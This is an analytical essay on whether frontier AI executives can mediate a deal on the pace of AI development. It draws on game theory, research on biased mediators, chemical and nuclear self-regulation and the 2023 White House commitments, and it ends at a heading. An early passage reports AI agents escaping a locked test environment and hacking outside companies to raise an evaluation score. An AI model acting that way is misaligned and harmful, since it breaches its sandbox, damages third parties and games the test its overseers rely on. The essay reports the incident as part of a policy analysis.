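# Can industry leaders mediate between AI accelerationists and safety advocates?

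## The dispute over pace and what a mediator would have to settle

The dispute over the pace of artificial intelligence is about how quickly companies should build more capable AI systems, how widely they should release them, and who should have the power to hold them back. The frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, disagree with each other and internally. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through Google DeepMind; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. Governments, investors, researchers and campaign groups have also taken sides. Accelerationists hold that companies should build and spread advanced AI quickly, with few new restrictions. Safety advocates hold that advanced AI carries risks severe enough to justify binding limits, outside checks or slower development.

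People have argued about a pause since at least 2023, but events in summer 2026 brought the argument into the companies' own planning. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was also alarmed by the pace of progress. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing far faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement.

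By the start of December the heads of several leading laboratories had publicly asked for limits on their own industry. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks of such appeals had produced no new laws and no real enforcement. The laboratories did sign a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted it. A mediator is a third party who helps disputants reach an agreement without the power to impose one. Zuckerberg runs one of the companies in the dispute, so he was at best an interested mediator, one with a stake in the terms. Whether an interested mediator can succeed depends a good deal on what the parties disagree about.

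### Five positions, and the people who hold several

The debate is a range of competing voices rather than a clash of two sides, as *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) puts it. Five positions on pace stood out in late 2026.

People who want to build AI fast and spread it widely see delay as harmful in itself. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, advised in September, "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). The Conf's *AI Triad* reports a Harvard discussion in November 2025 at which Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, argued that AI may automate mental labour as the steam engine automated physical labour, and that the result could be economic growth of 20% a year. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had put the case more harshly in 2023, writing that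 any slowing of AI would lead to deaths. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that safety was the developers' own job. Zuckerberg argued for spreading AI widely in an August essay that called concentration the biggest AI risk, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported.

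Amodei also wants to keep building, but under binding checks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks companies can build AI safely. He proposes a law that would require: risk assessments; outside testing and audits; evaluators who work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access; a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build the next one; and a government power to block models that are too capable for their safeguards. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, has said that "there is no path forward without regulation". Outside the industry, Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, told the Harvard audience that even a 10% chance of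 catastrophe justifies precautions, much as a traveller would refuse a flight with those odds.

In a coordinated slowdown, several developers go slower, each on condition that the others do. More than 1,200 laboratory employees asked Washington in July for the tools to do this if it became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported. On September 12 the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026). But supporters of a slowdown differ widely on how much time it should provide. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks the work needs many years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying very hard to negotiate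 an international deal. He would have American developers resume only if China seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

Others care less about how fast AI develops than about how capable it becomes. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In October 2025, more than 700 public figures, including five Nobel laureates and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, called for a prohibition on building it until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman took up a milder version on November 30, 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Those limits could rise, but developers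 would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI and concentrated power, would shift the discussion from pace to the harm already under way. At Harvard she argued that a few giant companies have defined progress as scale, which only they can afford, and that this is bad for markets, democracy and national security. She also warned that interventions meant to reduce the concentration of power can strengthen it. By that reasoning, a pact on pace among the largest developers could easily make the problem worse. Chris Hyams, a former head of the job site Indeed, shares part of her view. His *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (2026) gives harm to jobs, children, mental health and the climate the same urgency as the risk of extinction, so he also belongs with the safety advocates.

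Company heads are even harder to place. Axios has called Altman a leading proponent of acceleration, and his company backs investment in openly available AI. Yet he told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the employees' July statement. Axios reported in *AI's manifesto war* that his main topic during the same July meetings in Washington was the power of his next model, but by the end of November he wanted a cap on superintelligence. Amodei supports binding checks and a coordinated slowdown but rejects a pause. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body to test models before release, supported the direction of Amodei's September plan and endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact on human control. Musk, who runs a competitor, also backed the direction of Amodei's plan.

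This overlap should help a mediator, since few of the key people reject everything the others want. But it also makes their signatures harder to interpret, because a chief executive who has endorsed both speed and restraint can sign almost any text that is vague about which comes first.

### What they disagree about

Even people who want similar laws disagree about the size of the risk. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the dangers "very small". Lifland doubts that anyone is a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, and Sacks thinks the alarm is overdone. Bargaining cannot settle this dispute because it is about facts, or at least forecasts, and neither Sacks nor Lifland would believe a figure halfway between their own. Evidence can change people's views, as it did for Amodei. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were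 too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones, but changed his mind after the summer's acceleration and the OpenAI break-in. Even if everyone accepted the same odds, they would still disagree about values, because people differ on how much danger they would accept to have new medicines sooner.

Two sets of rivals might exploit a delay. The first is other American frontier companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage by Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A company that slows down alone may therefore lose its place. An agreement to slow down together can keep the others from exploiting the delay, provided each company can see that the rest are keeping to it.

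China is a harder question. Hyams, who sits on the board of a political fund that campaigns for AI guardrails, argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would not pull ahead, because they own an estimated 5% of the world's AI computing capacity and rely on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He thinks they would probably slow down too. His claim that China is "not close to catching up" looks too confident. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached frontier-level performance in July 2026, and Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Hyams's point about distillation is stronger. Amodei wants a crackdown on the practice, which would make little sense if Chinese developers gained nothing from American models. How far they could get without those models is unknown.

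Lifland concludes that a deal with China is probably unavoidable because the American lead is far shorter than the years of work he thinks safety requires. Amodei sees the threat of authoritarian states developing powerful AI first as a reason not to pause. American chief executives cannot settle this disagreement by reaching an agreement among themselves, because it depends on what Beijing would do, which is unknown.

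The question of who should decide is much better suited to negotiation. Sacks would leave safety to developers. Altman wants government to hold the tools and make the decisions, so that no single company controls them. Hassabis's proposed standards body is already something of a compromise, since industry would pay for it, the federal government would oversee it, and its voluntary reviews might later become rules. Parties can bargain over who funds such a body, who appoints its staff, whether it can block a release, and whom it covers. Sacks has a serious objection on coverage. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain, because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and makers of small custom models cannot. Exempting small developers would partly answer that objection, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates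 have long worried about small models too, especially ones that anyone can download and alter.

The dispute also concerns access to models. When a developer releases a model with open weights, it publishes the numbers that training produced, so anyone can run and modify the model. Huang argues that open models give cybersecurity defenders more tools. *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), in the Washington Examiner, summarises an op-ed in which Zuckerberg wrote that the defining question is who will have access to superintelligence. The objection to open weights is that no company can monitor or recall a model once strangers hold copies. Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter that Huang promoted in July, though it says it has never advocated a ban (Willison, 2026). Kak rejects a premise of the debate, arguing that access to a model does not bring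 a fair share of the value it creates.

Whether openness helps attackers more than defenders is a factual question, and the answer may differ between capabilities. A compromise could still require companies to test a model before publishing it. That order makes sense because publication, unlike a delay, cannot be reversed once people have downloaded the model.

People who disagree about the facts can sometimes agree on measures. Lifland disputes Amodei's view of the risk but supports his proposals for risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Parties can also write a conditional agreement, in which each promises to slow down if a test shows a certain danger, even if some of them expect that it never will. A mediator might get everyone to sign such an agreement, but they could still disagree later about whether the condition had been met. Lifland thinks contested judgement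 calls about blocking a model are practically unavoidable given the state of the science of risk assessment, and he prefers caps on the computing power that companies devote to AI research.

### Convening, mediating, pledging and regulating

The Harvard discussion, *AI Triad*, brought the parties to the dispute together but did little more. The Berkman Klein Center invited an accelerationist, a "safetyist" and a skeptic because, according to its announcement, such camps too often speak past one another. The moderator, Jonathan Zittrain, asked the audience to hum for the view they favoured. McGrail and Kak found that they both saw concentrated power as a major threat, but nobody was there to draft terms.

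A mediator carries terms between the parties and looks for a version each can accept. Huang's letter won support from competing companies, but collecting their signatures wasn't mediation, because he was rallying them behind a view he already held.

A pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise that no law requires and no authority enforces. A company can make one without a mediator or a second party, as Anthropic did in September when it promised to admit embedded evaluators. Regulation binds even companies that never agreed to it, which is the reason Amodei gives for wanting it: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

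One event can combine several of these. When a president hosts rival companies and they sign a text, the government has convened them, someone may have mediated, and the companies have made pledges. The September accord was voluntary and left the companies to police themselves, so it was not regulation, though the setting could suggest otherwise.

### Four questions to ask of any attempt

1. Who convened the parties, and with what stake? A government may want a quick success or a lead over China. A company head may want terms that cost rivals more than they cost his own firm. A stake does not disqualify anyone, but it suggests which clauses to read twice.

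2. What did the parties promise about pace? Commitments to test models or publish risk reports may be valuable and still leave the speed of development exactly where it was. The useful check is whether any signatory must do something later than it had planned, or must stop if a test goes badly. Even "pacing" needs a definition, since Amodei says that for him it does not mean halting training.

3. Who was absent? A developer outside the agreement can use the time that the others give up, and those inside know it. Chinese companies are the obvious case. Critics such as Kak matter for another reason: if nobody in the room thinks the largest companies have too much power, the text is unlikely to limit it.

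4. What can outsiders check afterwards? A promise to "prioritise safety" gives them nothing to look for. A date, a published document or a named external auditor, meaning someone outside the company who examines whether its safety controls exist and work, gives them something. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment on pace, because much of what matters happens inside a company long before it releases a model.

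## When interested parties can mediate and when voluntary codes hold

A developer that slows down risks falling behind if its rivals do not. Whether a mediator can reduce that risk, and whether companies will keep a promise to slow down when there is no penalty for breaking it, depends on what each would gain by going ahead while the others hold back. A small example from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, illustrates this.

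### Pace or race

Suppose two developers each choose either to pace themselves or to race, without knowing what the other will choose. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for a developer, counting profit, prestige and safety together. The two versions differ in a single entry.

| This developer | Its rival | Payoff in version A | Payoff in version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paces | Paces | 3 | 3 |
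| Paces | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Paces | 4 | 2 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |

In version A, racing is always the better choice. If the rival paces, racing earns 4 rather than 3, and if the rival races, it earns 1 rather than 0. So both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the label Axios applied to the AI laboratories in 2026.

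If a developer thinks its rival will pace with probability p, pacing is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 3p + 1. Racing is worth 1 more whatever the value of p, so even a guarantee that the rival will pace would not make pacing the better choice. A penalty on racing would, once it exceeds 1. If inspectors catch only one racer in four, the penalty has to exceed 4.

In version B, a developer that races alone gets only 2, because it also fears causing an accident. Racing is now worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, while pacing is still worth 3p, so pacing is better when p is above one half. Suppose each developer puts p at 40%. Pacing is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4, so both race, even though each would prefer that both pace. If a mediator they trust persuades each that p is really 70%, pacing is worth 2.1 and racing 1.7, so both pace without anyone being paid or threatened. In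 version A, the same news would leave pacing at 2.1 and racing at 3.1, so both would still race.

A mediator who only passes on information about the rival can therefore help in version B but not in version A. New evidence about the danger itself can move a developer out of version A if it lowers the lone racer's payoff of 4 by more than 1. Amodei's change of mind after the OpenAI break-in looks like a shift of this kind. A penalty of 2 that falls only on a developer that races while its rival is pacing would also turn version A into exactly version B, but the developers would still need some reason to believe each other.

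Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield applied similar reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety, and listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Each corresponds to a number in the example. Trust is p. The shared gain from cooperating is the 3, and the shared loss from failing to is the 1. A company's exposure if it cooperates alone is the 0, and the advantage of exploiting a cooperative rival is the 4 or the 2. The list is useful because it separates what a mediator can improve through conversation, such as trust, from what needs money, law or engineering to change, such as the profits from being first.

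### What a go-between has to know

In version B, developers cannot rely on each other's promises to pace. Andrew Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, points out that talk alone usually works when people want to coordinate, since nobody gains by lying about where to meet for lunch. But a developer in version B that has secretly decided to race gets 2 if its rival paces and only 1 if its rival races. It therefore has a reason to promise to pace, and the rival cannot tell that promise from an honest one.

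A go-between who knows only what the two companies have told him has the same difficulty. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, proved that across a wide class of bargaining disputes, such a mediator can achieve only what the parties could achieve by talking directly. Each party has a reason to lie to the mediator if his word can influence the other side, and being honest with him has no effect if it can't. The result holds whatever the mediator's own preferences are. Fey and Ramsay also reexamined records of international disputes from 1937 to 1985, in which earlier research had found that mediation helped. When they looked separately at mediators who carried messages and had no knowledge of their own, the effect disappeared.

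Their example of the alternative is Robert Gates, whom the United States sent to India and Pakistan during the crisis of 1990. Gates brought findings from American intelligence and war games, and told both governments that neither would gain from a war. The theorem covers parties who bargain over a settlement and can fall back on fighting, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy. Still, by that analogy, a competitor has one advantage over a well-meaning outsider, because the head of an AI company may be able to judge how close a rival is to its next model, or whether its safety tests are serious, and a retired diplomat could not. It is still unclear whether anyone should believe what that executive says.

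### Why bias can help or hurt

Kydd has given two answers to that, and they point in opposite directions.

In the 2003 model, one party is content with things as they are and must decide how much to concede to an opponent who might fight. The mediator has some evidence about the opponent's resolve, which is right 60% of the time in Kydd's illustration. Suppose the evidence suggests the opponent will back down. Under Kydd's formulas, if the mediator reports this honestly, the contented party offers half of what is in dispute, with a 20% risk of conflict. If he lies and warns that the opponent is ready to fight, the offer rises to about 58% and the risk falls to about 3%. A mediator who cares only about peace will lie. The contented party knows this, so it ignores his warnings even when they are true.

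A mediator who shares the party's interests is more credible. He dislikes needless concessions too, so when he says one is necessary, he probably means it. With the same illustrative numbers, he must care about the party's share at least 0.8 times as much as the party itself does, but no more than about 1.4 times. If he cared less, he would exaggerate the danger to get a deal, and if he cared more, he would hide a real danger to avoid giving anything away.

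Kydd illustrates the point with two wars. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, warned Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. It was true, but they thought he favoured the British and did not believe him. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin brought Serbia's leader a similar warning about NATO, and Serbia gave way. Russia was known to sympathise with Serbia, so its warning counted for more. (Scholars dispute how much the threat of invasion mattered in that case.)

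Applied to AI, the model suggests that a company head is most useful when he tells his own side what it doesn't want to hear. An accelerationist can tell other accelerationists that they must accept outside audits or face something worse from Congress, and they have reason to listen because he would be subject to the audits too. An interested mediator such as Zuckerberg would have much more trouble persuading safety advocates. If he told them that the industry would never accept binding limits and that they should settle for a voluntary code, they would expect him to say so whether or not it was true. That message would have to come from someone they regard as one of their own.

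The model also provides a rough way to judge a biased mediator's work, by whether his own side gave something up. Kydd cites Christopher Gelpi's research on international crises between 1918 and 1988, which found that a state challenging the status quo did worse when the mediator was its ally. Gelpi's mediators were often great powers that could offer rewards or make threats, so credibility may not fully explain the result.

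Kydd's second model, in *The Honest Broker* (2005), concerns trust rather than resolve and is closer to the pace-or-race problem. Each of two players may be trustworthy or untrustworthy. A trustworthy player prefers joint cooperation to exploiting the other (the payoffs of version B), while an untrustworthy player prefers to exploit (version A). Neither knows which kind it is facing, so a developer that fears an accident may race only because it suspects that its rival does not fear one. The mediator has some evidence about both players and speaks to each in private.

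Kydd proved that, in a single round of this game, both players can believe the mediator only if he would rather see no deal than see either of them exploit the other. He calls such a mediator exploitation averse. A mediator who favours one player doesn't meet this condition, because he would vouch for that player even when he expected it to cheat. A mediator who only wants an agreement doesn't meet it either, because he would vouch for everybody.

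The two results are compatible. In the first model, the mediator has to convince only one party, and about only one thing, so sharing that party's interests is enough. In the second model, he builds trust by convincing each party about the other, and he cannot favour each against the other. But he can prefer a moderate outcome, and then he shares an interest with each side because he does not want either to be cheated. The first model left out this possibility because its mediators either favoured one side or had no preference about the terms. A mediator who only wants the parties to get along is not credible in either model.

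Some of the disagreement among scholars is about what "neutral" means. Kydd notes that Robert Rauchhaus, using a model much like the 2003 one, found that neutral mediators can be believed about resolve. But Rauchhaus's neutral mediator prefers an outcome somewhere between the two offers, while Kydd's unbiased mediator doesn't care where the settlement falls. In *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues add a source of honesty that doesn't depend on preferences. They argue that mediators from democracies have more reason to be honest because a free press is more likely to expose deception. Company heads whose employees talk to reporters may face some of the same pressure.

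A competitor who tries to vouch for others has a worse problem than bias because, unlike Kydd's mediator, he must also choose whether to pace or race. If a company head persuades two rivals to pace and then races, he collects the lone racer's payoff, which in version A is the best outcome available. He would therefore give the same assurance that everyone will slow down if he meant to cheat. Talk won't solve this, but he could delay his own next model first, or let inspectors into his company before asking others to do so. Game theorists call such a step a costly signal, since a cheat would be less willing to take it.

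Repeated dealings can also help. In the repeated version of Kydd's second model, a mediator loses all future work if a player he vouched for later cheats. This threat can keep a moderately biased mediator honest, but not a strongly biased one. AI executives deal with each other for years, so a reputation for lying ought to hurt them. But reputation matters less when a large reward is close. Kydd makes this point about President Clinton at Camp David in 2000, where success would have been a tremendous reward and another such chance was unlikely. An executive who expects the next two years to settle who leads in AI may reason the same way.

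### What biased mediators put in agreements

The best evidence on how mediation works in practice comes from civil wars. Svensson (2009), in *Who Brings Which Peace?*, compared biased and neutral mediation using data from 124 peace agreements between 1989 and 2004. He argued that neutral mediators, who mostly want the war to end, hurry the parties into a lower-quality agreement. Biased mediators want to protect their own side, and they have the access to make it accept unfavorable terms. Consistent with this, biased mediation was more likely to produce power-sharing, third-party security guarantees and provisions on justice, all of which researchers generally consider good for a lasting peace.

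The outcome also depends on which side the mediator favours. *Research on Bias in Mediation* (Svensson, 2013) reports that mediators who leaned towards rebels tended to produce political power-sharing and outside security guarantees. Those who leaned towards governments were more likely to produce territorial power-sharing and amnesties for the government's people, and were also particularly effective at getting a settlement. Svensson's earlier article *Bargaining, Bias and Peace Brokers*, which covered internal conflicts from 1989 to 2003, explains why. A government that makes peace hands over authority, and it fears that the rebels will use their new legitimacy and access to take more. A mediator on the government's side can calm that fear.

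Frontier developers are in a position somewhat like the government's. They decide how fast to build, and any binding deal would take some of that power from them. Regulators and outside evaluators would gain access they might later use to ask for more. If the parallel holds, a company head could be good at reassuring other companies that one concession will not lead to many more. He would also probably include some equivalent of the amnesty, such as relief from liability or from stricter rules. The parallel is loose because Svensson studied third parties to a war, whereas a company head would have to obey the text he helped draft.

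Svensson's category of "insider-partial" mediators fits better. These are people who belong to the society in conflict and are not strictly neutral. They know things about the parties that outsiders would struggle to find out, and they remain in that society after the talks end, so they have strong reason not to lie. Svensson found that insiders raised the chance of a settlement but tended to take on the easiest conflicts. AI executives might likewise agree to share information about cyberattacks, where their interests are close, and never get to the question of how fast to develop AI.

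An article on E-International Relations, a website for scholarship on world politics, criticises this line of research for measuring success too narrowly. It argues that studies favourable to biased mediators count the peace deals those mediators produce, and that short time frames make forceful mediation look more successful because it gets signatures sooner. The criticism is partly fair. Svensson did examine the terms of agreements as well as whether they were signed, but a guarantee written into an agreement may not be honoured. Anyone judging an AI accord in its first months has the same difficulty.

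Using several mediators can avoid the choice between a biased one and a neutral one. Menninga (2023), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, finds advantages in efforts that include third parties biased towards each side. For AI, that might mean pairing an accelerationist executive with someone safety advocates trust, and having each deliver unwelcome news to their own camp.

### What the chemical industry's code achieved

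Companies that sign a voluntary code must also keep to it, and other industries have much longer records of what companies do after signing. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is among the most closely studied. Its American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash, writing for the US National Academies, observes that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that people regard as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe.

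According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified practices rather than results, so a company could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by redesigning a factory or by using less office paper. Each year, companies assessed their own progress and submitted a report signed by their chief executive, with no outside check required. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors may impose on each other.

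To find out whether membership made a difference, King and Lenox used the federal government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of those companies, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and compared each plant's actual emissions with that estimate.

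The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that did not. They were also dirtier than others in the same line of business. After joining, they did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not sped up improvement.

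Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. The models also explained little of the variation between companies. The industry did get much cleaner, cutting its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The code may have helped indirectly. Improvement accelerated after 1990, but only among non-members, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it.

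They attribute the members' record to opportunism. A code that nobody checks makes good and bad companies look alike. It also works as a kind of insurance, because a member can point to the code after an accident as proof that it was not negligent. A dirty company therefore has good reason to join without cleaning up. An AI developer could use a safety pledge in the same way, so signing one is weak evidence that a company is careful.

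Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) reached a harsher conclusion in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, a later study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Because companies choose whether to join, a difference between members and others might reflect the sort of company that joins. They therefore predicted membership from facts that should not affect pollution at the plant in question, such as the characteristics of the company's other plants. They estimated that plants whose owners took part raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase equaled roughly four years of that decline.

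By then the industry had changed the programme. Its defenders told the Duke Chronicle in 2002 that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that a new security programme required third-party verification. From 2005 every participant needed independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. The poor results above therefore come from the version without this requirement. Andrew King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that his research with Lenox had helped the programme to achieve its promise, and cited a federal report. His view is encouraging because he had been a critic, but it does not show whether emissions fell.

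### What was different about nuclear power

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted. The institute is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. In a detailed 1994 study, Joseph Rees judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

The institute's assessments of its members' plants carried the threat of action by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the institute had twice shown the commission its assessment of a member, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Although there were only two cases, every operator knew that a bad assessment could close its plant, while chemical companies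 had nothing comparable to fear from Responsible Care.

In terms of the pace-or-race example, the commission supplied the penalty, and the institute's assessments made a careless operator more likely to incur it. King and Lenox concluded that codes probably need explicit sanctions applied by informed outsiders. King described similar conditions in a later essay for the Tuck School of Business. He wrote that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members, often use third parties to check compliance, and give members a forum for revising the rules.

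Shared liability is harder to assess. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear accidents, every reactor operator must contribute to a common fund if damage at any one plant exceeds that plant's insurance, so each company has a financial interest in how the others run their reactors. Yet chemical companies were also hurt by each other's failures, through their common reputation, and this did not make them keep to their code. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that when a failure hurts the whole industry, each company is tempted to leave the effort to the others. A shared loss can give companies a reason to want a code, but it may still take inspectors and penalties to make them follow it.

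Two industries are too few to show which of these features mattered most. Nuclear power also had the advantage of fewer companies than chemicals, and government regulation limited the competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to one that did not. Frontier AI developers are fewer still, but they compete much harder. The nuclear commission could already close a reactor when the institute brought it a bad report, while Amodei is still asking Congress for a power to block dangerous models.

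## The White House commitments of 2023

No federal agency had the power to block an AI model in 2023. While President Biden's administration prepared an executive order on AI, it asked the leading companies for promises. In May, Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On July 21, Biden hosted seven companies at the White House to announce eight voluntary commitments, according to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

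Eight more companies joined on September 12: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024 and brought the total to sixteen. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer signed.

Nobody mediated between accelerationists and safety advocates in the White House commitments of 2023. The administration proposed the terms itself, and only companies signed them. Vice President Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders that July, but in a separate meeting.

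### What the companies promised

The full text, in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023), starts with red-teaming, in which people probe a model to find its flaws. The companies promised to test, with independent experts, whether their models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or hack computers, and whether the models could control physical systems or copy themselves. They would also look for social harms such as discrimination. The companies promised to store the weights of unreleased models securely, limit access to staff who needed it, and run a programme for detecting insider threats. For AI-generated sound and images, they would develop watermarks, signals embedded in the content, or other data showing where the content came from.

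Outsiders can check some of these promises much more easily than others. The table compares all eight, and adds the average score that the sixteen signers received on each in Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

| Promise | What outsiders can check | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release, with outside experts | Published results, but not how thorough the tests were | 35% |
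| Share information on risks with companies and governments | Who belongs to a forum, but not what members tell each other | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Very little, since most security measures are secret | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | The rules of the reward programme | 34% |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | The output itself | 92% |
| Report publicly on major new models | Whether a report exists, but not whether it is complete | 64% |
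| Research risks to society, protect privacy and children | Published research, but not how much authority safety staff have | 55% |
| Build AI to help with society's greatest challenges | Projects, but with no standard for how much is enough | 35% |

The July commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release a model as capable as GPT-4 without having to publish a report on it. When the second group of companies signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to each signer's own most advanced model.

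None of the eight promises concerned the speed of development, so an accelerationist could have signed them all without agreeing to slow down. The companies promised to test before release, but they did not promise to delay or cancel a release if the results were bad, and each could decide how long to spend on testing. OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week, according to a Washington Post report cited in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. An OpenAI whistleblower told the Post that colleagues had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to launch. The eighth promise encouraged more development by committing companies to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems" for purposes such as detecting cancer early.

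### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a verbatim excerpt, such as whether the company limited access to model weights to the relevant staff and whether it reported its safety evaluations. They looked for answers only in what the companies had published up to December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the excerpt described.

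Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the rest. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so the wording left a lot to judgement. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments. They ask, for example, what would count as satisfactory "protection of children".

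The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%. Apple came last with 13.3%, or four points, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. Every company had reported what its models could do, which also helps to market them. None earned the point for helping citizens to understand the technology.

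The companies scored lowest on securing model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results, because Palantir scores zero in their text and full marks in their table. Weight security ranks last either way, and the overall average changes by less than a percentage point.

Companies also scored badly on red-teaming, the first promise on the list. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of testing for every kind of risk the commitments named. They were also the only companies to earn the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models directly.

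The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence before the cutoff, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. Inflection's score supports this explanation. The other six July signers took the top six places, and all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four of them founded days after the signing. Inflection signed on the same day but never joined the Forum, and it scored 36.7%, below the September average. Size and a focus on frontier models probably explain more than signing early. Some later signers hardly develop models, so a promise to guard unreleased weights barely applied to them.

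### What a score based on disclosure misses

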